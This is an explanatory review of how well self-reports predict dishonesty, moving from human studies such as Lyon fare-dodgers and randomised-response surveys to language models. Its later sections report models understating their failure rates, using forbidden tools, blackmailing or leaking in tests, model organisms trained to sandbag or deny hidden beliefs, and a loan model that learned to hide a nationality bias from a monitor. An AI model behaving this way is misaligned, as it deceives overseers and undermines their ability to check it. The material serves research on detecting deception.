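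During the session, passengers rolled a three-coloured die in private for a prize of €0, €3 or €5. They then played a game in which they decided whether to buy a €1.70 ticket for imaginary bus journeys, knowing there would be no inspections. The researchers could see each passenger's decisions in this game but not their die roll. Finally, passengers reported how many times in ten trips they travelled without a ticket.

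| Passengers | Number | Claimed the €5 prize (33% expected) | Fares dodged in the bus game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ticket, admitted fare-dodging | 69 | 64% | 55% |
| No ticket, denied fare-dodging | 33 | 64% | 23% |
| Ticket, admitted fare-dodging | 65 | 40% | 44% |
| Ticket, denied fare-dodging | 77 | 51% | 15% |

Passengers without a ticket claimed the top prize more often than ticket holders (64% against 46%). The correlation between having no ticket and claiming the top prize is about .18, or about .29 after allowing for people who really rolled the winning number. Self-reported fare-dodging was much less informative about these claims, since 52% of passengers who admitted it claimed the top prize, compared with 55% of those who denied it.

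The bus game gave a very different result. Passengers who admitted fare-dodging dodged 50% of the imaginary fares, compared with 18% for those who denied it. A researcher who had used only this game would have concluded that the self-reports were quite accurate, even though a third of the passengers without a ticket had said they never travelled without one. These passengers claimed the top prize as often as those who admitted fare-dodging.

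Dai and colleagues suggest that the passengers who denied fare-dodging cared about their image and so behaved better in the game, where the researchers could check their decisions. If so, the same wish to look honest contaminated both the self-report and the criterion. But the game was also about fares, and the passengers answered the fare-dodging question soon after playing it, so some may have tried to make their answers consistent with their play.

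Researchers also miss some dishonesty in the die task if they count only claims of the top prize. Nobody has a reason to falsely report the €0 result, so multiplying the 11% who reported it by three suggests that about 33% were fully honest. At most 28% lied whenever necessary to get €5. The rest were partial liars, who might claim €3 after rolling €0. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi's experiment had given similar estimates, with 39% honest and 22% lying for the highest payment.

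The Lyon study compares one small lie with another small offence, so it does not show that die rolls predict embezzlement. Dai and colleagues review some evidence on other kinds of misconduct. Prisoners' dishonesty in a coin-toss task was related to the offences they had committed in prison, and nurses in India who reported higher die rolls were more likely to be absent from work. But a study of market sellers found little correlation between cheating in an abstract laboratory task and cheating in more natural settings. That study had only 17 dishonest sellers, too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

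A questionnaire and fare-dodging can each correlate fairly well with lying in a die task but only weakly with each other. Low Honesty-Humility correlates about .26 with willingness to lie about a die roll, and such lying correlates about .29 with having no ticket in Lyon. If dishonesty in the die task were the only thing connecting the questionnaire to fare-dodging, the two would correlate only .26 × .29, or about .08. The true correlation could be higher, because Honesty-Humility might affect fare-dodging in ways that the die task does not measure. To measure that correlation, researchers would have to give the questionnaire to people whose fare-dodging they also observe.

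Dai and colleagues recruited another 35 passengers who had just paid a fine for travelling without a ticket. Of these, 43% claimed the top prize, well below the 64% for other passengers without a ticket. The fine may have made them temporarily more honest, or people who pay their fines may already be more honest than other fare-dodgers. In the bus game, however, they dodged 42% of the fares, close to the 45% for other passengers without a ticket. Known offenders can therefore be a misleading sample of offenders in general, and how misleading may depend on the test.

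### Asking about offences indirectly

Researchers with court records can ask convicted people about their offences and count the denials. Survey researchers have used this method to test questioning techniques that protect the respondent. The oldest of these is randomised response, which Stanley Warner introduced in 1965.

Suppose each cashier draws a card from a pack. On 70% of the cards is the statement "I have stolen from an employer", and on the other 30% is "I have never stolen from an employer". She says whether the statement is true without showing the card, so the answer "true" does not reveal whether she has stolen. If T is the share of cashiers who have stolen, P is the share of cards with the first statement and A is the share of "true" answers, then

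A = T × P + (1 − T) × (1 − P)

Rearranging this gives Warner's formula:

T = (A + P − 1) / (2P − 1)

If 34% of the cashiers answer "true", the estimate is (.34 + .70 − 1) / (1.40 − 1), or 10%.

The cards protect respondents but add noise to every answer. When 10% of cashiers have stolen, this design needs about 16 times as many respondents as a direct question for the same precision, assuming that everyone is truthful. The noise also makes the answers a poor criterion for individuals, because a questionnaire's correlation with them would be only about a quarter of its correlation with theft.

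The crosswise model uses the same algebra without cards. The respondent considers a sensitive question and a harmless one, such as whether her mother's birthday is in January or February, and says only whether her two answers are the same or different. About one birthday in six falls in those months. If 2% of cashiers have stolen, about 82% should answer "same", because most people would answer "no" to both questions.

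In a list experiment, one group gets a list of harmless statements and says how many are true. A second group gets the same list plus a sensitive statement. If the average is 2.10 for the longer list and 2.00 for the shorter one, about 10% of the second group have the sensitive trait. This method also requires large samples when the trait is rare. If the counts have a standard deviation of about 1, estimating a 2% theft rate to within one percentage point would take roughly 77,000 people in each group. Researchers have also tried list experiments on language models.

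These methods work only if respondents trust the protection and follow the instructions. Wolter and Preisendörfer (2013), in *Asking Sensitive Questions*, compared randomised response with direct questions in 552 face-to-face interviews with people convicted of minor criminal offences in a German metropolitan area. Randomised response did not produce a higher rate of admission. Respondents' need for social approval even tended to affect misreporting more with randomised response than with direct questions.

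A sample of only convicted people cannot show whether a method leads innocent people to make false admissions. Every "yes" in such a sample is correct, so a method that made people answer "yes" at random could look like an improvement. Researchers also need respondents known to be innocent.

### False admissions by honest people

Höglinger and Jann, in *More is not always better*, created a sample with both cheaters and honest people. They analysed data from 6,152 online participants, who each played one of two dice games for a chance to win a $2 bonus. In the private game, players silently predicted a roll and later said whether they had been right. In the recorded game, they had to roll a six on a digital die to win, and the computer stored the result. Players then answered questions about whether they had reported honestly, directly or through one of three indirect methods.

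About 25% of players cheated in the private game, but 10% of those cheaters admitted it when asked directly. In the recorded game, where players could guess that researchers might check, about 5% cheated, and about 70% of the cheaters admitted it. The second admission rate is imprecise because that game's direct-question group had only about 20 cheaters. The large difference still suggests that people admit cheating more readily when someone could find out anyway. Different kinds of people may also have cheated in the two games, and those willing to cheat when they might be observed may be franker in general.

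In the private game, the crosswise model gave a cheating rate of about 15%, while direct questions gave less than 5%. Researchers often assume that a higher estimate is more accurate for behaviour that people want to hide, and by that rule the crosswise model would have seemed much better.

The individual results show why that conclusion was wrong. The crosswise model detected 28% of the cheaters, but it also classified about 11% of the honest players as cheaters. Roughly 7 of the 15 percentage points in its estimate came from cheaters and 8 from honest players. In the recorded game, where direct questions gave an accurate overall rate, false positives made the crosswise estimate about 8 points too high.

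Höglinger and Jann suspect that confusion caused the false positives, though their study could not establish this. Random answering would be enough to produce them. A person who answers "same" or "different" at random affects the estimate as if she had a 50% chance of being a cheater. If about 23% of honest players answered this way, the false-positive rate would be between 11% and 12%, as it was in the two games.

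When a behaviour is rare, such errors distort the estimated rate as badly as false alarms distort screening. Suppose that 2% of cashiers steal and a method identifies every thief, but also counts 11% of honest cashiers as thieves. The estimated theft rate would be .02 + (.98 × .11), or 12.8%. Even a false-positive rate of 1% would raise the estimate to almost 3%. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this bias.

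The other indirect methods had few false positives, but they did not clearly improve on direct questions. With one version of randomised response, the estimated cheating rate among honest players was negative, which can happen if people refuse to say "yes" when the procedure requires it. In the recorded game, indirect methods detected fewer cheaters than direct questions did, although the differences were at most marginally significant. Some players who would have admitted cheating when an answer could be checked may have used the added privacy to deny it.

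The participants were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and the bonus at stake was small. Some players may also have believed that a later roll counted, and so denied cheating by mistake rather than dishonestly. But these errors should affect all the methods, so they do not explain why the crosswise model had far more false positives.

### Labels for lies

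If researchers could tell from people's words whether they were lying, they could use those judgements as a criterion when no record existed. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 289 reports on computer programs that try to detect lies in human statements. Across 3,653 classification models, the average accuracy was 74.4% when lies and true statements were equally common. Newer language models did not do noticeably better than simpler methods.

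When lies are rare, verdicts of that accuracy would be almost as poor a criterion as the model's admissions about its letters. If a program is equally accurate for lies and truths, and 2% of the people it judges are lying, a questionnaire's correlation with the verdicts would be about 15% of its correlation with lying.

The accuracy figures depend on how researchers decided which statements were lies. In a mock crime, they can check each participant's account against what she did. More often, they tell some participants to lie and others to be truthful, without being able to check what either group says. A participant told to be truthful may still invent a detail, and one told to lie may describe something that happened to her.

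Accuracy was 5.7 percentage points higher in analyses with such uncheckable labels than in those with verifiable ones, after adjusting for other differences between studies. Loconte and colleagues suggest that assigning people to lie or tell the truth may make lies and true statements easier to tell apart. The programs may then partly detect how people respond to an instruction to lie, which may differ from how they lie by choice. When researchers inferred the labels from plausible indirect evidence, such as a judge's decision, accuracy was 5.2 points lower than with verifiable labels. Weak labels can therefore make a lie detector look better or worse than it is. Only 36 of the 289 reports used statements that researchers could fully verify.

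## Language models' self-reports compared with their behaviour in tests

Researchers can check a language model's self-reports more thoroughly than a person's, because they can put the model in the same situation hundreds of times and record every reply. In most of the studies below, models' self-reports predicted their behaviour poorly. Answers about one specific behaviour were better predictors than answers about personality, but this was partly because the self-report stayed in the conversation during the test. Some of the remaining accuracy may have little to do with the particular model that answered.

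### Personality profiles and advice

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave language models two questionnaires written for people, one on the Big Five traits and one on self-regulation. The answers looked like a coherent personality. The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant reduced the variability of the answers by 40% for the Big Five and 45% for self-regulation. It also strengthened the links between traits, mostly in the directions psychologists find in people. For example, models that described themselves as more conscientious also described themselves as better at regulating their behaviour.

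Han and colleagues then tested 12 of these assistants on tasks adapted from psychology. In the sycophancy task, they gave each assistant a moral dilemma, then repeated it after a user's contrary opinion and recorded whether the answer changed. In the honesty task, each assistant answered factual questions, half of which involved invented names or things. It rated its confidence when it answered and again on review. Other tasks measured risk-taking and stereotyping.

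About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, compared with the 5% expected by chance. But only 52% of the significant links ran in the direction found in people, close to the 50% expected by chance. Han and colleagues also told models to act as an agreeable character. Self-reported agreeableness rose sharply, but sycophancy changed only weakly and inconsistently across three wordings of the instruction.

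It is debatable whether a model's questionnaire scores should have to relate to its behaviour in the same direction as in humans. If agreeable models were consistently less sycophantic, the questionnaire would predict sycophancy and still fail this test. However, the directions also varied between traits, tasks and families of models, so a buyer could not simply reverse the scores. Another weakness is that the dilemmas in the sycophancy task have no correct answer, so a model that changes its answer after reading another opinion may not be flattering anyone.

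A questionnaire might also fail because its items have too little in common with the test. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* addresses this by basing the test on the items. The researchers reworded each item as a claim about the advice a model gives, such as recommending that people who are upset with someone try to see that person's side. They then wrote scenarios in which a user seeks advice on two options, one that fits the claim and one that goes against it, and kept 2,262 after human checks. To compare self-reports with behaviour, they used only scenarios that divided human annotators, so that a model's choice would reflect its own leanings rather than an obvious right answer.

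All 25 models in that study rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. This is limited evidence of a mismatch, because nobody can say how often a model that rates itself 3 out of 7 would recommend acting on impulse if its rating were accurate. Better evidence is that models that rated themselves higher on a trait often did not show more of it in their advice than models that rated themselves lower. The study covered empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, so it does not test claims of honesty.

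*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) lists several studies in which models' stated preferences or values did predict their behaviour in particular settings. One is *When do LLM preferences predict downstream behavior?* (2026), by Katarina Slama and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute. A stated preference isn't a claim to be honest, but these results suggest that how well a self-report predicts behaviour depends on what the model is asked.

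### Questions about the specific behaviour

Kocielnik and colleagues, a team that overlaps with Han's, tested whether the Big Five questionnaire was part of the problem. They gave 11 models both that questionnaire and questions based on the theory of planned behaviour, which predicts a particular act from a person's attitude to it, the social pressure they feel, their sense of control and their intention. The models then completed four tasks.

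The table shows average correlations within each model, across runs with different settings. The last two columns show how well the self-reports and the behaviour each matched between the two arrangements.

| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Match between self-reports | Match between behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty (confidence ratings) | .67 | .53 | .81 | .45 |
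| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | .59 | −.02 |
| Risk-taking (card game) | .22 | .12 | .23 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .52 | .98 |

The Big Five traits predicted almost nothing about behaviour in the tasks, even within one conversation. For each of the first three tasks, the most predictive trait had a correlation of only .06 or .07. Of 88 correlations between a trait and a task, three were significant at the 5% level, fewer than the roughly four expected by chance.

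The negative figures for implicit bias mean that a model's answers were more stereotyped in runs where it had stated a stronger intention to avoid bias. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected this, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. The self-reports are therefore useful for predicting bias here, but taking them at face value would lead to the wrong conclusion.

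The results also varied widely between models. Within one conversation, Claude 4.5 Haiku averaged .75 across the tasks, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged −.53. In separate conversations, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B still had clearly positive averages.

Kocielnik and colleagues add that differences between models' self-reports correlate with differences in their behaviour, which would make self-reports useful for choosing a model. However, a study of 11 models has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about .76 or higher. The two studies with 25 models, the one on advice and the earlier one by Contreras, conflict with Kocielnik and colleagues' finding.

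### A self-report that stays in the conversation

The sycophancy questionnaire had two versions, one about relying on independent judgement and one about deferring to others when uncertain. The correlation between models' answers and their sycophancy in tests fell from .47 to about zero when the questionnaire was given in a separate conversation. Kocielnik and colleagues found that a model asked to evaluate a policy tends to adopt it without being told to.

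Suppose a model defers to users in 50% of trials when no questionnaire comes first, in 30% after questions about independent judgement, and in 70% after questions about deferring. If its answers also lean towards whichever policy the questions describe, a researcher will find a strong correlation between self-report and behaviour. But no questionnaire comes first in ordinary use, so the model will defer to users half the time regardless of what it told the researcher.

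This is criterion contamination, because the questionnaire caused some of the variation in behaviour. It can also make a model look safer than it is. An auditor who asked about independent judgement and then ran the test in the same conversation would record a sycophancy rate of 30% instead of 50%. Kocielnik and colleagues warn that such audits could systematically underestimate sycophancy in deployment.

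The last two columns of the table suggest that changes in behaviour caused the collapse. Models' self-reports of sycophancy were much the same in both arrangements, but their behaviour in one was, on average, uncorrelated with their behaviour in the other. For Qwen 235B the correlation was −.96, so the settings that made it most sycophantic in one arrangement made it least sycophantic in the other.

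A model can report its overall rate of sycophancy accurately even when the correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour is near zero. The study compares runs of the same model with different temperatures (a setting that controls randomness), random seeds and instructions. If those settings have no lasting effect on sycophancy, there are no lasting differences between runs for the self-reports to predict.

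Kocielnik and colleagues also gave the models 30 characters to play, in case the settings were too slight to create lasting differences. The characters made self-reports more stable across conversations in three quarters of the combinations of model and task. But they did not restore the link between self-reports and behaviour in any of the nine models that had lost it, and the correlation for honesty fell from .53 to .38.

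### Confidence as a proxy for honesty

Honesty is the most encouraging row in the table, but the task measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. One of its two outcomes is the Brier score, which is the average of

(stated confidence − result)²

where the result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is 90% confident scores .01 if it is right and .81 if it is wrong, and a lower average is better.

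The Brier score depends on knowledge as well as candour. Suppose one model answers 90% of the questions correctly and always states 90% confidence, while another answers 60% correctly and always states 60%. Both report their accuracy perfectly, but the first scores .09 and the second .24, where lower is better. A researcher who treated the score as a measure of honesty would wrongly conclude that the less knowledgeable model was less honest.

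The task is also a deficient criterion, because nothing in it rewards deception. A model could rate its confidence accurately on trivia and still lie to a customer about a late parcel. An overconfident model would score badly even if it never said anything it believed to be false. The task's other outcome, the change in confidence on review, has the same limits. A self-report that predicts these scores could help someone decide how far to trust a model's stated confidence, but it is weak evidence about whether the model lies.

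To test for lying, researchers first have to establish what the model takes to be true. MASK, a set of tests that Blandfort and Pawar used, does this by asking the model neutrally about a statement. The model then gets instructions that pressure it to say the opposite, and its new answer counts as a lie if it contradicts the neutral one.

### Predicting failure rates in nine evaluations

A model's self-report can match its behaviour without drawing on information specific to that model. If most AI assistants give way more often on questions about law than on questions about arithmetic, a self-report based on that general pattern will look like self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar designed their study to distinguish self-knowledge from knowledge of AI assistants in general.

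Their sycophancy evaluation uses multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects, 20 per subject. The model answers a question, and the user then insists that a different option is right. The failure rate for a subject is the share of correct answers that the model abandons. Separately, the researchers describe the situation and ask the model in how many of 100 such cases it would change its answer. The score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates across subjects, so it is high when the model predicts more failures in the subjects where it fails more often. A model that predicts the same rate for every subject scores zero.

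Blandfort and Pawar used 34 of the subjects to choose the best wording for each method, then scored the methods once on the other 23. They treated most of the other evaluations similarly and wrote down 13 predictions before scoring. Nine predictions held, one held in part and three failed.

The 12 model entries came from nine models. Six were small or mid-sized. The other three, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each took part twice, with and without a reasoning stage before the answer. In the table, "items shown" means the model saw the test questions or scenarios before predicting.

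| Behaviour | Direct self-report | Items shown, about itself | Items shown, about AI agents in general | Items shown, other models about themselves | Other models' measured behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer | .03 | .37 | .43 | .43 | .67 |
| Lying under pressure (MASK) | .08 | .20 | .37 | .17 | .73 |
| Picking a wrong answer that earns more points | .02 | .29 | .38 | .53 | .89 |
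| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | .00 | .06 | .43 | .28 | .46 |
| Breaking an airline's policy for a customer | .01 | .11 | −.09 | .24 | −.09 |
| Handing a customer over to a human | .08 | .22 | .02 | .21 | .38 |
| Blackmail, leaking or letting someone die | .19 | .18 | .27 | .32 | .30 |
| Demographic bias in decisions | −.11 | .26 | .26 | .29 | .31 |
| Answering correctly | .06 | .43 | .40 | .62 | .83 |
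| Average | .04 | .24 | .28 | .35 | .53 |

Direct self-reports were almost useless for ranking situations, averaging .04, partly because models often denied the tested behaviour in every situation. On the forbidden-tool evaluation, all of them predicted a rate of zero for every scenario. Showing the models the items raised the average to .24, still less than a third of what the noise ceilings allowed.

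### Controls that remove the self

Asking a model about "capable AI agents in general" worked as well as asking it about itself. With the test items shown, the general question averaged .28 and the question about the model itself .24, a difference within the margin of error. However, the general question still described the situation as happening to "you", so the model might have imagined itself and reported the result. In a further test on the six smaller models, Blandfort and Pawar rewrote everything around the test items in the third person. Every version scored between .32 and .38, with no clear difference between questions about the model and questions about assistants.

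The average of other models' predictions about themselves correlated .35 with a model's behaviour, higher than the model's own prediction did. This is weaker evidence against self-reports than it seems, because averaging many predictions reduces the random error present in a single one. If ten models' predictions each correlated .25 with a given model's behaviour and .5 with one another, their average would correlate .34 with that behaviour.

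Blandfort and Pawar avoided this problem by scoring each model's answers against its own behaviour and against every other model's. The answers correlated .27 with the model's own behaviour and .25 with the others'. That difference of .02 is too small to count as evidence of self-knowledge, and the questions about AI agents in general produced a similar difference.

Giving a model its own record did not create an advantage either. When the models saw their measured rates in some situations and predicted their rates in the others, they averaged .19. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same records, averaged .28. Because Claude Sonnet 4 might be a better forecaster, the researchers also had each of the six smaller models read every model's record. On average, they predicted no better from their own records (.24) than from the others' (.25).

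Other models' measured behaviour was the best predictor, at .53, but using it in an untested situation requires testing those models there first. It shows how much of a model's pattern of failures is shared with other models. After allowing for that shared pattern, direct self-reports added nothing detectable. Predictions made with the items shown still added a little (a partial correlation of .12), mostly on sycophancy and demographic bias. That could come from self-knowledge or from a careful reading of the questions that the other models' average behaviour does not capture.

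More capable models did not give clearly better self-reports. On the four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, the three leading models' direct self-reports scored .02 higher than the smaller models', with an interval from −.12 to .17, so a modest improvement is possible.

Testing a model on newly invented scenarios did not predict its behaviour well either. Another model wrote scenarios from a description of each situation, and the researchers measured how the tested model behaved in them. The average correlation with rates in the original evaluations was only .14, though it reached .56 for blackmail, leaking and letting someone die. The shop's invented customer letters may also predict behaviour poorly.

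### How much there is for a model to know

If all models fail in the same places, a model has little to know about itself that isn't also true of the others. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much is left over with

self-specific share = 1 − (r/c)²

Here r is the correlation between a model's measured rates and the other models' average rates, and c is the noise ceiling for that model. Dividing r by c corrects for noise in the measured rates. Squaring the result gives the share of repeatable variation that the other models account for, and the rest is specific to the model.

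Suppose r is .72 and c is .90. Then r/c is .80, its square is .64, and the self-specific share is 1 − .64, or .36. Self-reports that perfectly matched this part of a model's behaviour, and no other part, could reach a correlation of √.36 × .90, or .54.

The estimated share of variation specific to each model was only about .04 for answering correctly, because models find the same subjects hard. Perfect knowledge of that part alone could not produce a correlation above .20, so failing to detect self-knowledge there is only weak evidence that models lack it. For breaking the airline's policy, the share was about .97, which left a model much more to know about itself, yet its predictions scored .11 even when it was shown the items.

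That failure has other possible explanations, though. The model saw only the opening of a potentially long exchange with a customer, so it had to predict the whole exchange as well as its own choices. The final test also had only seven tasks, and with seven points, two unrelated measures will typically correlate at about .4, positively or negatively. Demographic bias is a better test, because the model saw the whole question and the share was still .76. On that test, asking about the model itself and asking about AI agents in general both scored .26.

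The share also depends on which other models are in the comparison. Adding a close relative of the tested model could raise r and shrink the share, even though the tested model would be unchanged. The share is an upper limit on what a model could report, since a model may have stable habits it cannot describe. Blandfort and Pawar use the figures to rank the evaluations rather than as precise amounts.

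### Lower forecasts in the first person

Asking models about "you" changed the size of their predicted rates more clearly than the order, and the changes were flattering to the models. On the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehaviour, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for capable AI agents in general. The gap was nine points when they were shown the items. Where a high rate reflects well on a model, as in answering questions correctly, models predicted rates seven points higher when asked directly about themselves.

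The wording may also change how a model interprets the question. In the tests on the six smaller models, 72% of direct answers about "you" were exactly zero, compared with 49% when only the subject changed to AI agents. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that "would you" leads a model to state a policy ("I would not"), while a question about assistants leads it to estimate how often something happens.

Direct self-reports were sometimes more accurate than the higher predictions from the general question. For picking wrong answers that earn more points, self-reports were on average two percentage points below the measured rates, while predictions from the general question were 31 above. Across all nine evaluations, the general question gave predictions that were 7 points too low on average, compared with 19 for self-reports, but its typical error was slightly larger, at 27 points compared with 25.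 Its average was closer because its overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out, whereas self-reports were more consistently too low.

Someone who wants to know whether models tend to understate their failures should therefore also ask them about assistants in general. Adding a fixed 15 points to each self-report would be a poor substitute, since the gap ranged from 6 to 32 points. Blandfort and Pawar did this analysis after seeing the test results, so another study would need to confirm the size of the gaps.

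### Ignorance or denial

Models might know their failure rates and deny them, and some results suggest that denial affects their answers. Telling a small Gemini model explicitly that the behaviour in question was picking a wrong answer for points lowered its average prediction from 75% to zero and made its answers less informative.

If models knew their own behaviour well but denied it, a list experiment might reveal that knowledge, because the model says only how many of the listed behaviours it would engage in, not which ones. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with the six smaller models on four evaluations. The estimated rates had a correlation of .00 with behaviour (interval −.09 to .10). They did not extend the method to the larger models because it had already used about half of all the calls they made to obtain predictions.

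Other methods of reducing denial worked only in isolated cases. A slang version of the question, with a reassurance that models do this all the time, reached .47 for one model on the forbidden-tool evaluation but failed with the others. Randomised response also reached .47 for one model on sycophancy. That result relied on how often the model chose the answer that gave it deniability, and the researchers needed other data to tell whether choosing it more often meant more sycophancy or less.

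These failures make hidden self-knowledge less likely but do not rule it out. A model might not treat a count as private, and training that discourages it from admitting misconduct could also lower the count. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their methods cannot fully distinguish ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

### Training a model on its own record

Researchers can also try to teach a model about its own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar measured how four models answered groups of yes-or-no questions, then fine-tuned each model on its own results. In a training example, the model was given several questions and asked in how many of 100 similar cases it would answer yes. The correct reply was the measured figure.

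All four models became better at predicting this behaviour on new groups of questions, but the training also changed the behaviour. The study measured how much more readily a model endorses a behaviour when doing so means answering "yes" rather than "no". This difference changed by about 27 percentage points in Llama 3.3 70B and about five in Gemma 4 31B.

Suppose that a model gives way in 30% of trials and researchers train it to report that rate. If the training lowers the actual rate to 20%, the report is out of date. Training the model again on the new figure might change the rate again. The report is accurate only if training leaves the rate unchanged. Researchers therefore have to measure the behaviour again after training, because checking the model's report against the old rate would give the wrong score.

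Even when a model's self-reports match its behaviour after training more closely, the improvement may not reflect self-knowledge. After training, the correlation between Gemma's self-reports of demographic bias and its behaviour rose by .41. But training also made Gemma more typical, so the correlation between other models' behaviour and Gemma's rose by .12. Subtracting this increase leaves a gain of .29. For Llama, the same subtraction reduces the gain from .22 to .09.

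The gains did not spread widely. Blandfort and Pawar also trained models to predict features of their next reply to a single prompt, using a method Binder and colleagues published in 2025. Llama's accuracy on new kinds of question rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the average correlation between its general self-reports and its behaviour rose only from .18 to .19. A model can therefore become good at predicting its next answer without becoming much better at reporting how often it gives in, lies or breaks a rule.

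### Models that never failed the test

Blandfort and Pawar could score only 93 of the 108 combinations of model and evaluation. In six, the measured rates were too noisy. In the other nine, the model never misbehaved in the final test, so there were no differences between situations to predict. GPT-5.5, for example, did not blackmail, leak or let anyone die in 24 scenarios with 20 runs each. Its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 0.6%, or 12% if only the 24 scenarios count as independent trials.

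The study thus leaves out the cases where failures are rarest, in which a developer has the least behavioural evidence and might most want to rely on a self-report. Failures were often common in the remaining cases. On the forbidden-tool evaluation, models predicted they would never use the forbidden tool but used it in about 42% of trials. It is unknown whether models are equally poor at predicting something they do once in 10,000 replies.

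A model could also have a clean record because it recognised the test. If it behaves well only when it detects an evaluation, an accurate prediction of its ordinary behaviour would count as an error. All nine evaluations are public, so models may have seen them in training, and Blandfort and Pawar had no control that could detect whether models recognised the tests.

The results also depend on which models were tested. Most assistants learn from similar text and go through similar training, which may be why one model's answers fit another's behaviour so well. If a model had an unusual fault, such as lying only about refunds, neither other models' records nor a question about AI agents in general would reveal it, and these results give little reason to expect that the model's own forecast would.

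## Self-reports from models known to have misbehaved

Researchers can test whether a model would admit to an unusual fault, such as lying only about refunds, by creating the fault themselves. They can fine-tune a model to lie about refunds, or pressure an ordinary model until it lies, and then ask it what it did. A model organism is a language model deliberately trained to have a known fault so that researchers can test methods on it.

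Surveys of convicted people can't reveal false admissions unless researchers also question innocent people. A similar comparison is easy with models, because researchers usually still have the original version without the fault and can ask it the same questions. But they also have to judge correctly whether the faulty model knew its statements were false. If a model believes its false statement is true, it is accurate when it denies having lied, and a researcher who counts that denial as another lie will underrate the model's self-reports.

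### Lies, reflexes and changed beliefs

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. It focuses on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

Simpler causes can produce the same outward behaviour. A stick insect misleads predators without doing anything. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may expect its owner to draw the wrong conclusion, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining, habit is the more likely explanation.

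Smith and colleagues discuss a model that another team trained to assess loan applications. One copy of the model summarised each application, and another made the decision from the summary. Training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured backgrounds in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to hide the bias, or it may only have acquired a habit of describing some nationalities harshly. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely because the training was so narrow. If the model denied hiding a bias, it would be lying in the first case but honestly mistaken in the second.

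Researchers often get models to deceive by giving them a role, such as a press officer who has to explain a product recall. The model may treat this as fiction and not intend to mislead anyone. A prompt can also change what the model takes to be true, so that it sincerely contradicts an earlier answer. Both objections apply to tests such as MASK, which count such a contradiction as a lie.

Researchers can get around the problem by ignoring intent and looking only for statements that the model believes to be false, but they still need to know what it believes. They can also read the reasoning trace that some models write out before they answer. Smith and colleagues consider this sound for current models but possibly not for future ones. They think model organisms are promising, but point out that a model's beliefs and motives are about as hard to establish after fine-tuning as before it.

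### Checking what a model organism believes

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) uses the simpler definition, in which a lie is a false statement that the model believes to be false. A model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. Training might instead have led it to believe the claim, or to produce the words as a reflex.

The three researchers, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reviewed seven families of openly available model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. For three of the families, the creators had checked only that the intended behaviour appeared. One set of models underperforms on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Its creators wrote that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging," so asking such a model whether it sandbags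 is a poor test of its honesty.

The best evidence of belief came from models trained to assume every user is a woman, or every user is a man, and to deny knowing the user's gender. But the original "female" version still assumed the user was male in 23% of new tests.

Cooney and colleagues therefore built 13 organisms of their own from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters each. They planted each of seven hidden behaviours in both models, then dropped one of the 14 combinations because that model did not lie consistently enough. The behaviours include inventing academic citations about AI safety, deliberately doing badly on maths questions in English, and giving uncritical praise to anyone who appears to work at Anthropic. To make each organism, the researchers wrote instructions describing the behaviour and recorded the model's answers to about 2,000 questions under those instructions.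 After GPT-5.5 made small corrections to the transcripts, the researchers removed the instructions and fine-tuned the model on what remained.

They kept only replies in which the reasoning trace clearly showed the hidden belief. For example, they asked one organism to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French. It wrote in its trace that the user was female, and it chose the feminine forms of the French words. When they asked whether it knew the user's gender, it wrote in its trace that it did and that it should deny this, then said it had no such information.

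The training transcripts included reasoning traces, so an organism might just imitate their wording. Cooney and colleagues checked for this with new kinds of question that made the planted belief relevant without asking about it. The gender organisms acted on the belief in 60% of cases with the older Qwen model and 78% with the newer one. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions. These results are much better evidence than the behaviour alone that the organisms held the belief, but they don't prove that the organisms held it in every conversation.

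### Lie detectors on the verified organisms

Cooney and colleagues used the organisms to test four lie detectors. Three rely on signals other than the words of the reply. The statement probe is a classifier that looks for signs of deception in the model's internal activity as the model writes. The "did you lie?" probe asks the model whether it lied in its last message and examines its internal activity as it answers, regardless of what it answers. The unrelated-questions detector asks the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and uses the probability the model gave to each answer.

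The table shows median results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest replies it passes, so .50 is chance. The accuracy index is the one used earlier for the polygraph.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, models told to lie | Balanced accuracy, verified organisms | Accuracy index, models told to lie | Accuracy index, verified organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
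| Statement probe | .85 | .52 | .91 | .75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | .81 | .65 | .87 | .75 |
| Unrelated questions | .85 | .50 | .93 | .62 |

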